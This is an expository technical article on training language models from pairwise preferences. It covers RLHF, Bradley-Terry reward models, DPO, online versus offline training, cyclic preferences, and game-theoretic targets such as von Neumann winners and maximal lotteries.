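# Training Language Models on Pairwise Preferences as a Game, Without a Scalar Reward

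## Training a language model on comparisons

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. People, or other models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they pick. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts the picks into a numerical score for every response and trains the model to raise that score. A smaller family of methods does without the score. It treats training as a contest between two models and looks for a model that no rival beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach for language models.

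Both approaches treat a language model as a probability distribution over responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). The model can give different responses to the same prompt, and training moves probability from some of them to others.

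### Why people compare instead of scoring

Comparing two responses is a small task for a labeler. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologizing politely and proposing a new deadline, the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy, and the labeler picks the first. Scoring each response out of ten would be harder, even though scores look more informative. The labeler would have to apply the scale consistently across hundreds of unrelated responses, and one labeler might give a seven to a response that another would give a five.

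Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from the judgments of contractors, who watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long. The researchers found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons were also a better training signal on the robot tasks, though on Atari neither kind of label was consistently better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that comparisons from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were less noisy than scores and typically faster to collect. But each comparison carried less information, so comparisons give the better estimate only when their noise is low enough.

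Recent studies also mostly find that comparisons are more consistent than scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of expert judgments of paintings, five experts agreed with one another more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic dimension. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) uses a stricter test, converting each rater's scores into the comparisons they imply, and still finds direct comparisons more consistent. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, model judges also graded more reliably with two responses side by side than with one response and a detailed rubric.

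However, judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, for example if they all favor whichever answer is longer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that judges are more likely to favor long answers, or whichever answer comes first, when they compare answers than when they score each one separately, and that comparisons can contradict one another.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard pipeline took its familiar form with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it from GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the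 team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts to raise the scores that the reward model gave the language model's outputs. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Getting from rankings to scores takes an assumption. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, supposes that each response has a score r(x, y) and that the difference between two scores fixes how often judges prefer one response to the other:

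P(y ≻ y' | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y')] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, judges prefer A with probability σ(1), about 73%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. One justification for the formula is that it follows exactly if a judge perceives each score with a random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The developer fits r by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')) summed over all compared pairs, where y is the response that won.

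The assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose a response C scores 0, and judges prefer B to C 73% of the time. Because A scores 2 points more than C, the formula requires that judges prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if they would choose differently when asked to compare the two.

With scores in hand, the last step is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π. The reference policy μ is the fixed starting model, usually the one that imitates the written answers. The KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from it, as the average of log [π(y | x)/μ(y | x)] over responses from π, and τ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it has seen, and without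 a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

The solution π⋆ multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. The objective equals a constant minus τ times the KL divergence from π to π⋆, so no other policy can do better. Suppose again that A and B have scores 2 and 1, and that μ gives each a probability of one half. At τ = 1, the solution produces A 73% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it produces A about 22,000 times as often as B, although judges would still pick B in 27% of comparisons.

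Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. Developers therefore approach π⋆ by policy gradient. They sample responses from π, score them, subtract the penalty, then raise the probability of responses that beat a baseline and lower the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an extra network to supply the baseline and limits the size of each update. Zeng and colleagues describe newer variants, such as RLOO and GRPO, that do without the extra network. These sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each one's score with the average score of the whole group or of the other responses in it.

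### Direct preference optimization, offline and online

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the reward model and the sampling. Take logarithms in the exact solution and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ log [π⋆(y | x)/μ(y | x)] + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. Substitute the difference into the reward model's loss, put the policy in training in place of π⋆, and for each pair in which y beat y' the loss becomes

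−log σ( τ log [π(y | x)/μ(y | x)] − τ log [π(y' | x)/μ(y' | x)] )

This is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. Minimizing it raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against the reference policy. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model because the policy itself defines the score, as τ log [π(y | x)/μ(y | x)]. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

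In its original form, DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by another model. These pairs don't cover every possible response. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three responses, where the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. The loss reaches its minimum once the second response has probability zero, regardless of whether the freed probability goes to the first response or to the third, which is absent from the data and has zero probability under the reference policy.

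The remedy is to collect comparisons on responses from the current policy. In iterative training, the developer trains on a batch of comparisons, generates new responses with the updated model, gets them judged and repeats. In fully online training, this happens at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual recipe for online DPO: generate several responses per prompt from the current policy, score them with a reward model, pair the highest with the lowest, apply the DPO loss, and repeat. Whoever or whatever judges the responses is called the preference oracle, which may be a group of people, a trained model or a prompted language model.

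An early case for fresh responses came from Christiano and colleagues. When they gathered labels only at the start of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and volleyed endlessly. For language models, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same loss and the same original preference data and changing only the source of the responses. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better on all four of their datasets. Their models were not the strongest of the day, so it was unclear whether the gap would persist in stronger ones.

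It has held up since, at least on the benchmarks that researchers in this area use most. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model 805 instructions and reports its win rate, the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the model's response to one by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge favors long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a length-controlled win rate, computed by fitting a regression to the judge's choices with a term for the difference in length and then setting that term to zero. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from real users. A judge model compares each response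 with one by an older GPT-4, seeing the pair in both orders.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treated offline and online training as two ends of a range. They varied how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights, from after every training step (fully online) to never (offline). They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, took preference labels from a reward model, and used GPT-4o as the benchmark judge.

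| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Updating the generator every ten steps gave 61.1% on AlpacaEval, so most of the benefit remains when the generator is slightly out of date. Responses grew longer during the online runs, and Lanchantin and colleagues concede that the policy may have exploited the reward model's bias toward length. But online training also beat offline training on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked without a judge. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training and to 58.7% with online training.

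### Preferences without a score

Everything so far rests on r. To do without it, take the comparison itself as the basic quantity. The preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that the oracle prefers y to y' for prompt x; when the oracle is a population, that means a person picked from it at random. Munos and colleagues require only that the function be antisymmetric:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x)

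For any two responses, the probability that the first is preferred and the probability that the second is preferred add up to one. If 70% of raters prefer the first, then 30% prefer the second, and a response compared with itself has a probability of one half. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition, but so do many others, including cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

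Two policies can be compared through their responses. The win rate of π over π', written P(π ≻ π'), is the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over prompts x, with y sampled from π and y' from π'. Suppose that on some prompt π answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, while π' always answers C. If A beats C with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.3, the win rate on that prompt is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. The raw win rate on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval is measured against one fixed π', so a model can do very well on the benchmark and still lose to a model other than π'.

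### Training as a game

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the remaining terms. A player receives a payoff of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. A player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. A mixed strategy instead chooses among the moves at random with set probabilities. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625 on average. The excess over 0.5, which is 0.125 here, is the mixed strategy's exploitability. Playing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero, because every opponent then earns 0.5 on average.

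When both players use the one-third mixture, neither can gain by changing strategy while the other does not. A pair of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that every two-player constant-sum game with finitely many moves has a Nash equilibrium if players may mix their moves.

In the language-model version the moves are responses, and a policy, being a distribution over responses, is already a mixed strategy. One player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'). The other chooses π' and receives the rest, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Munos and colleagues define the goal of training as the policy that does best against its worst-case opponent:

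max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The solution is a Nash equilibrium policy. Because the game is symmetric, this policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Researchers who study dueling bandits, where an algorithm learns from comparisons between options instead of from rewards, call such a policy a von Neumann winner.

If Bradley-Terry scores exist and the policy is free to give its best response every time, maximizing the average score and solving the game lead to the same response. Without that freedom, the two objectives can favor different policies even under Bradley-Terry. For example, one policy's responses might score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another's always score 1. The first has twice the average score, 2 against 1, but wins only about 41.5% of comparisons, because a win counts the same however large the margin. Reward-based training would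 therefore choose the first policy, while the game objective favors the second. Training on the game objective continues until no policy can beat the current one more than half the time.

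## Preferences that run in cycles

The main argument for training on a game, rather than on a score, is that some preferences can't be scored at all. Preferences are intransitive when three responses A, B and C to a prompt x satisfy

P(A ≻ B | x) > 1/2, P(B ≻ C | x) > 1/2 and P(C ≻ A | x) > 1/2

Cycles of more than three responses need no separate treatment. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, any set of responses with a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

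### What is not a cycle

A cycle is defined by probabilities, so one contradictory set of answers does not establish one. An oracle that flips a coin for each of the three comparisons gives cyclic answers a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes), although all three probabilities are one half. Distinguishing a cycle from noise requires asking the same questions repeatedly. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) describes two extreme cases. One judge shuffles the candidates before each run and answers according to the shuffled order, so it never contradicts itself within a run, but its rankings are worthless. The other judge has intransitive preferences, because it follows a fixed cycle and gives the same contradictory answers every time.

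Labelers who have no preference between two responses are a separate case. If the form requires them to pick one, their picks are random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that this distorts the strength of preference that a reward model learns. The remedy is to let labelers declare a tie.

Disagreement between people doesn't imply a cycle either. Suppose 60% of raters rank A above B above C, and the other 40% hold the reverse ranking. The two groups disagree about every pair, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so its preferences are transitive. *REBEL* (2024) treats high disagreement among annotators as a sign of intransitivity, but disagreement alone doesn't show that.

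The same example does break the Bradley-Terry model, which would turn the two 60% majorities into a 69% majority for A over C. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact test: Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds, log [P/(1 − P)], add up to zero around every loop of compared responses. A set of preferences can fail this test badly without containing a cycle. In an example from *The Network HHD* (2020), the loop of win probabilities (0.51, 0.51, 0.51) is barely a cycle, while (0.99, 0.99, 0.49) is not a cycle but is much further from anything that scores could produce.

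### How consistent people produce a cycle

Three raters with ordinary rankings are enough:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and each rater's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May applied the same reasoning to a single person with several criteria. If ranking the responses by accuracy, brevity and tone gives the same three orders as the raters' rankings, anyone who picks whichever response wins on two of the three criteria will also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

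No score can represent these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some score puts every pair in the right order, though it need not satisfy the Bradley-Terry formula. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from the three raters gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It would make the same predictions for a population with no preferences, even though these three raters have firm, conflicting rankings.

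If each rater has a consistent ranking, the strength of such a cycle is limited. A single ranking agrees with at most two of the three links A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If each link held in 90% of comparisons, they would add up to 2.7, which means at least some raters would be contradicting themselves.

### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

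The standard evidence that preferences run in cycles comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, which Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) cite in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tversky offered students pairs of gambles whose prizes fell from $5 to $4 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Students tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbors, because the chances looked almost the same. They tended to choose the better chance when comparing the two extremes, which made their preferences cyclic.

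Tversky's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. He ran the main experiment on eight students, selected from 18 because a preliminary session suggested that they would choose in cycles. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that variable choices of this kind can come from someone whose ranking is always consistent but changes from time to time.

Researchers now raise the same question about language models. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests a model's choices against a standard that forbids majority cycles and against a mixture of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes the cycles in one model's choices to switching among several coherent orderings. The distinction matters less in training than in psychology, because the algorithm uses only P(y ≻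 y' | x), and a mixture of rankings can make that function cyclic just as a crowd of raters can.

### Counts in model judges

When a language model is the preference oracle, researchers can count the cycles in its preferences directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges from 2023 compare responses to AlpacaEval instructions, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' responses were cyclic on about 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality, and on about 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in both cases, only slightly below what random choices would produce. Much of this came from position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts. But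 GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where the order made no difference.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four later models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even at these low rates, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. The cycles were concentrated in some documents, and on the worst one, 30% of one judge's triples were cyclic. Gupta and Kumar then reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles. The repaired rankings were not consistently closer to human rankings, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise.

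*Who can we trust?* (2026) supports this. When a judge's answers cycled often, using only which response won, without the judge's stated probabilities, generally improved a Bradley-Terry ranking more. Pokharel and colleagues also note that weaker judges produced more cycles across earlier studies. None of the judges in these counts is close to today's best models, so current rates are probably lower.

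### Counts in human votes

The largest human dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyzed 33,000 conversations from the site and found a cycle among lower-ranked models, but otherwise mostly reproduced the site's own ranking. Xing also analyzed votes from the site and found that the log-odds summed around loops of models differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. The proposed explanation is that voters have limited attention and notice some differences in quality more easily than others, so their votes don't reflect all differences equally.

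*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million votes on 129 models and traced much of Bradley-Terry's error to comparisons between related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts. These larger gaps favor the same model that Bradley-Terry does, so they don't amount to cycles. Correcting the odds barely changed the leaderboard, and preference models that can represent cycles predicted new votes almost no better than those that give each language model a single score.

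The Arena results are good evidence against widespread cycles between models, but weaker evidence against cycles between responses, because they average over many prompts and averaging can hide cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no three of their 20 models formed a cycle, even though some did on individual instructions.

Nobody seems to have counted majority cycles in human preferences over responses to the same prompt. Counting them would require many raters to judge all three pairs among three responses, and the usual data are poorly suited to this. InstructGPT's labelers, for instance, ranked outputs, and one person's ranking can't contain a cycle. Developers who find cycles may remove them. The pipeline behind the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reward models looks for cycles and near ties in human labels, and corrects or down-weights labels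 that conflict with a trusted reward model. This is reasonable if the cycles are mistakes, as some probably are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations do not express preferences at all. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Why more responses make a cycle more likely

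In place of such counts, advocates of the game often cite a theorem by Liu and colleagues. Suppose at least three labelers each rank n responses, independently and with every possible ranking equally likely. Voting theorists call this assumption impartial culture. The probability that the majority preferences contain at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches certainty exponentially fast.

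Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, whose outcomes are independent under impartial culture, where each labeler is equally likely to hold any ranking. The chance that at least one of the ten triples is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 responses, split into 100 triples, it is 99.7%. Liu and colleagues also simulated three responses, drawing at random the share of the population that holds each ranking, and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

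Impartial culture describes people judging text poorly, because it makes gibberish as likely to be ranked first as a correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, which gives each response a weight. A labeler ranks responses from the top down, picking each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as n grows, and the theorem's constants now depend on those bounds. This model lets responses differ in quality, but it still assumes that labelers' rankings are independent draws from one distribution.

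The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because it concerns whether any cycle exists, not what share of triples are cyclic. In the three-labeler example, that share is 5.6% on average, whether there are three responses or 300. A cycle may also be harmless if some other response beats all its members. Liu and colleagues give an example in which A, B and C form a cycle but a fourth response beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. A response that beats every other one is a Condorcet winner, and always producing it solves the game. Liu and colleagues prove that Condorcet winners also become rare as n grows, but far more slowly. With three labelers, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n.

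### The case against scalar rewards

The argument for dropping the score has three premises: that a population's preferences cycle, that a score cannot represent a cycle, and that this omission makes the trained model worse.

It is hard to dispute that preferences sometimes cycle, but there is little evidence that they often do so among the responses a model actually produces. Cycles might be most common there, because responses from a single policy tend to be similar in quality, and Xu and colleagues found more cycles among closely matched models. However, a wrong choice also matters least when the responses are closely matched. If each preference in a cycle of three responses is held by only a 51% majority, any of the three will do about as well as the others.

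A score can't express a cycle, as the one-line proof shows, but in practice it seems to fit preference data nearly as well as a model that can. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a component for cycles to an ordinary reward model built on Gemma-2B-it. The addition improved the result on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%, and did particularly well on the part of the test that deals with ties. Together with the Arena results, this suggests that scores capture most of what can be learned from present data.

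But a score that fits well on average can still rank the wrong response first, even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Xing, raters prefer A to B and A to C with probability 60% each, and B to C with probability 88%. A beats both rivals, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first because B beats C so heavily.

Whether the lost information harms the trained model depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. If 34% of a large population hold the first of the three rankings in the table and 33% hold each of the others, A gets a slightly higher score than B or C. A policy that maximizes reward then always answers A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. If one percentage point moves from the first ranking to the second, the policy always answers B. In both cases, the equilibrium of the game would mix all three answers in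 nearly equal shares. Swamy and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in a simulated task with built-in cycles, where the reward-based method always settled on a deterministic policy.

The KL penalty considerably reduces the problem. The scores of A and C differ by only about 0.03 here, so at τ = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the exact solution produces A just 1.3 times as often as C. The collapse would occur only with a much weaker penalty.

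Reward models have a second defect, which a stronger penalty would not fix. Munos and colleagues prove that when Bradley-Terry fails, the best-fitting scores depend on the mix of responses in the comparison data. The fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, not its win rate against each rival. In the balanced two-thirds cycle, if 80% of the sampled responses are B and 10% each are A and C, then A wins 62% on average and gets the highest score. If 80% are A instead, C gets the highest score, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

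Some of the premises are therefore better supported than others, and good results from a game-based method don't by themselves support them. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, cite the theorem of Liu and colleagues as a reason to go beyond scores. But the practical algorithm they test has a language model rate each response separately, then builds its training pairs from the ratings. Ratings can't contain cycles, so any gain must come from something other than representing them.

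Even without cycles, the two objectives can disagree under Bradley-Terry when the policy is restricted, which is another argument for the game. Munos and colleagues construct a case with scores of 0 for A, log 9 (about 2.20) for B and log 2 (about 0.69) for C, in which the policy must produce A twice as often as B. Answering A two thirds of the time and B one third gives an average score of 0.73. Always answering C gives only 0.69 but wins 50 of 99 comparisons against that mixture. A KL penalty can impose roughly this restriction if the reference policy favors A over B by two to one and the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near that ratio.

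A margin of 50 to 49 is tiny, but the margin was larger in the earlier example of a policy that scores 10 a fifth of the time. The disagreement arises because maximizing the average score, unlike maximizing the win rate, assumes that one response with a score of 2 is worth two responses with a score of 1. Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to predict which response wins a comparison, and nothing in the comparisons supports that assumption.

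## What counts as best when preferences cycle

When preferences cycle, every response in the cycle loses to another one, so "the best response" needs a definition. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has several, and they can disagree. One example is enough to separate them. Suppose an oracle compares three responses to a prompt with these probabilities:

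P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7, P(C ≻ A) = 0.6

The three preference probabilities add up to 2.1, slightly more than a population of consistent raters could produce. This oracle's preferences must therefore sometimes be inconsistent, as a model judge's might be.

### Choosing a single response

No response beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the largest number of others, by whatever margin. Each response beats exactly one, so all three tie. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate against the others:

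| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.45 |

A is the Borda winner, even though C beats it 60 to 40.

A Bradley-Terry fit also gives the highest score to the response with the highest average win rate, if the developer samples all pairs equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) contains a short proof. The fit reproduces each response's average win rate, and the average win rate it predicts rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher average win rate must also have a higher score. In the example, B and C get equal scores, and A's score is log 1.5 (about 0.41) higher. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually loses to C 60% of the time.

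*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) concludes that RLHF without a KL penalty amounts to always producing the Borda winner. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the fit then ranks responses by their number of majority wins, as Copeland's rule does, and A, B and C all get the same score. (The terms are easy to confuse. Swamy and colleagues liken reward-based training to finding a Copeland winner, but their formula adds up margins, which makes it a Borda winner by the definitions here.)

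### Choosing a mixture

To find the von Neumann winner, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which it produces A, B and C. It must win at least half the time against each of them, so its win rate minus one half can't be negative:

- against A: 0.1c − 0.3b ≥ 0, so c ≥ 3b
- against B: 0.3a − 0.2c ≥ 0, so 1.5a ≥ c
- against C: 0.2b − 0.1a ≥ 0, so 3b ≥ 1.5a

Together these give c ≥ 3b ≥ 1.5a ≥ c, which is possible only if all the terms are equal. Since the probabilities sum to one, the only solution is A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. It ties every option:

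- against A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against B: 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5
- against C: 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

An opponent who mixes the three responses can't do better either, because the win rate against a mixture is an average of these three numbers. By contrast, a policy that always answers A has an exploitability of 0.1.

In a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so an option can improve and still lose share. If A beat B 90% of the time instead of 80%, A's share would fall from 33% to 29%, and C's would rise from 50% to 57%. The mixture is meant to protect against the strongest challenger, not to reward each response for its wins.

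### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, gave the von Neumann winner its name and showed that every set of pairwise preferences has one. The proof needs only the minimax theorem and antisymmetry. With finitely many responses, which a maximum length guarantees, the minimax theorem says that the order of the two players' choices doesn't matter:

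v = max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π')

Antisymmetry lets us replace P(π ≻ π') on the right with 1 − P(π' ≻ π). Subtracting from one turns the maximum into a minimum and the minimum into a maximum, so the right-hand side becomes

1 − max over π' of min over π of P(π' ≻ π)

This equals 1 − v, because the expression after the minus sign is the definition of v with the players' names swapped. So v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. The policy that attains the maximum therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent.

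If there is a Condorcet winner w, the policy that always produces w is the only von Neumann winner. Any other policy sometimes produces a different response, which beats w less than half the time. When it does produce w, it ties, so its overall win rate against w is below one half.

Without a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner can look less natural. Dudík and colleagues construct five options of which the fourth beats three of its four rivals and has the highest average win rate. The von Neumann winner mixes the first three options equally and never uses the fourth, which loses to that mixture about 51.7% of the time. Such cases seem rare. In their simulated web search preference data, the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner (an option that beats the most rivals) more than 99.9% of the time.

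### Duplicate responses

Language models can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a sensible definition of "best" shouldn't depend on how many copies of an answer are among the candidates. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. The Borda and Copeland winners lack it. If the example had three copies of C instead of one, with all preferences unchanged, B would beat all three. Its average win rate would rise to 57.5%, while A's would fall to 50% and each copy of C would have 47.5%. B would then be the Borda winner, and a Bradley-Terry fit on evenly sampled pairs would rank it first. B would also be the only Copeland winner, with three victories to one for each other answer.

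The von Neumann winner still gives A probability 1/3 and B probability 1/6, and it can split the remaining 1/2 among the copies of C in any way. This is because a mixture's win rate depends only on the total probability it gives the copies, and a duplicate opponent is no harder to beat than the original.

This protection covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the mixture, however close it is to the original. Suppose two responses tie exactly, so that any mixture of them is a von Neumann winner. Adding a paraphrase of one that beats both by 50.1 to 49.9 makes the paraphrase a Condorcet winner, which takes all the probability. Halpern and colleagues also describe a modified Bradley-Terry fit that makes reward models less sensitive to copies by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors. Its scores are stable under near-copies, provided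 the developer can say which responses count as close.

### Maximal lotteries

Germain Kreweras proposed this idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over options.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) gives the main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries, based on two consistency requirements. First, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. Second, adding variants of one option should leave the other options' probabilities unchanged, and the variants should split that option's probability in proportion to what each would get if they were the only options. No rule without lotteries meets both requirements, and under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that does. The theorem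 describes the electorate by the fraction of voters with each set of preferences, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to finite numbers of voters. For developers, the first requirement means that if two preference datasets have the same solution, pooling them keeps that solution.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose maximal lotteries as the target for aligning language models. They prove that Nash learning already has this target if raters who are indifferent between two responses pick at random. They also cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries uniquely satisfy versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. But the 2020 theorem restricts how individuals may rank lotteries, so it avoids Arrow's impossibility result only in a narrower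 setting.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favorite color. Two of five voters ranked red above green above blue, and the other three ranked blue above red above green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red wins more of the voters' pairwise comparisons, 7 to 6. The model learned to answer red almost every time when trained with RLHF, and blue when trained with a self-play method from Swamy and colleagues. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF produced a model that answered blue, although no voter's ranking of red and blue had changed.

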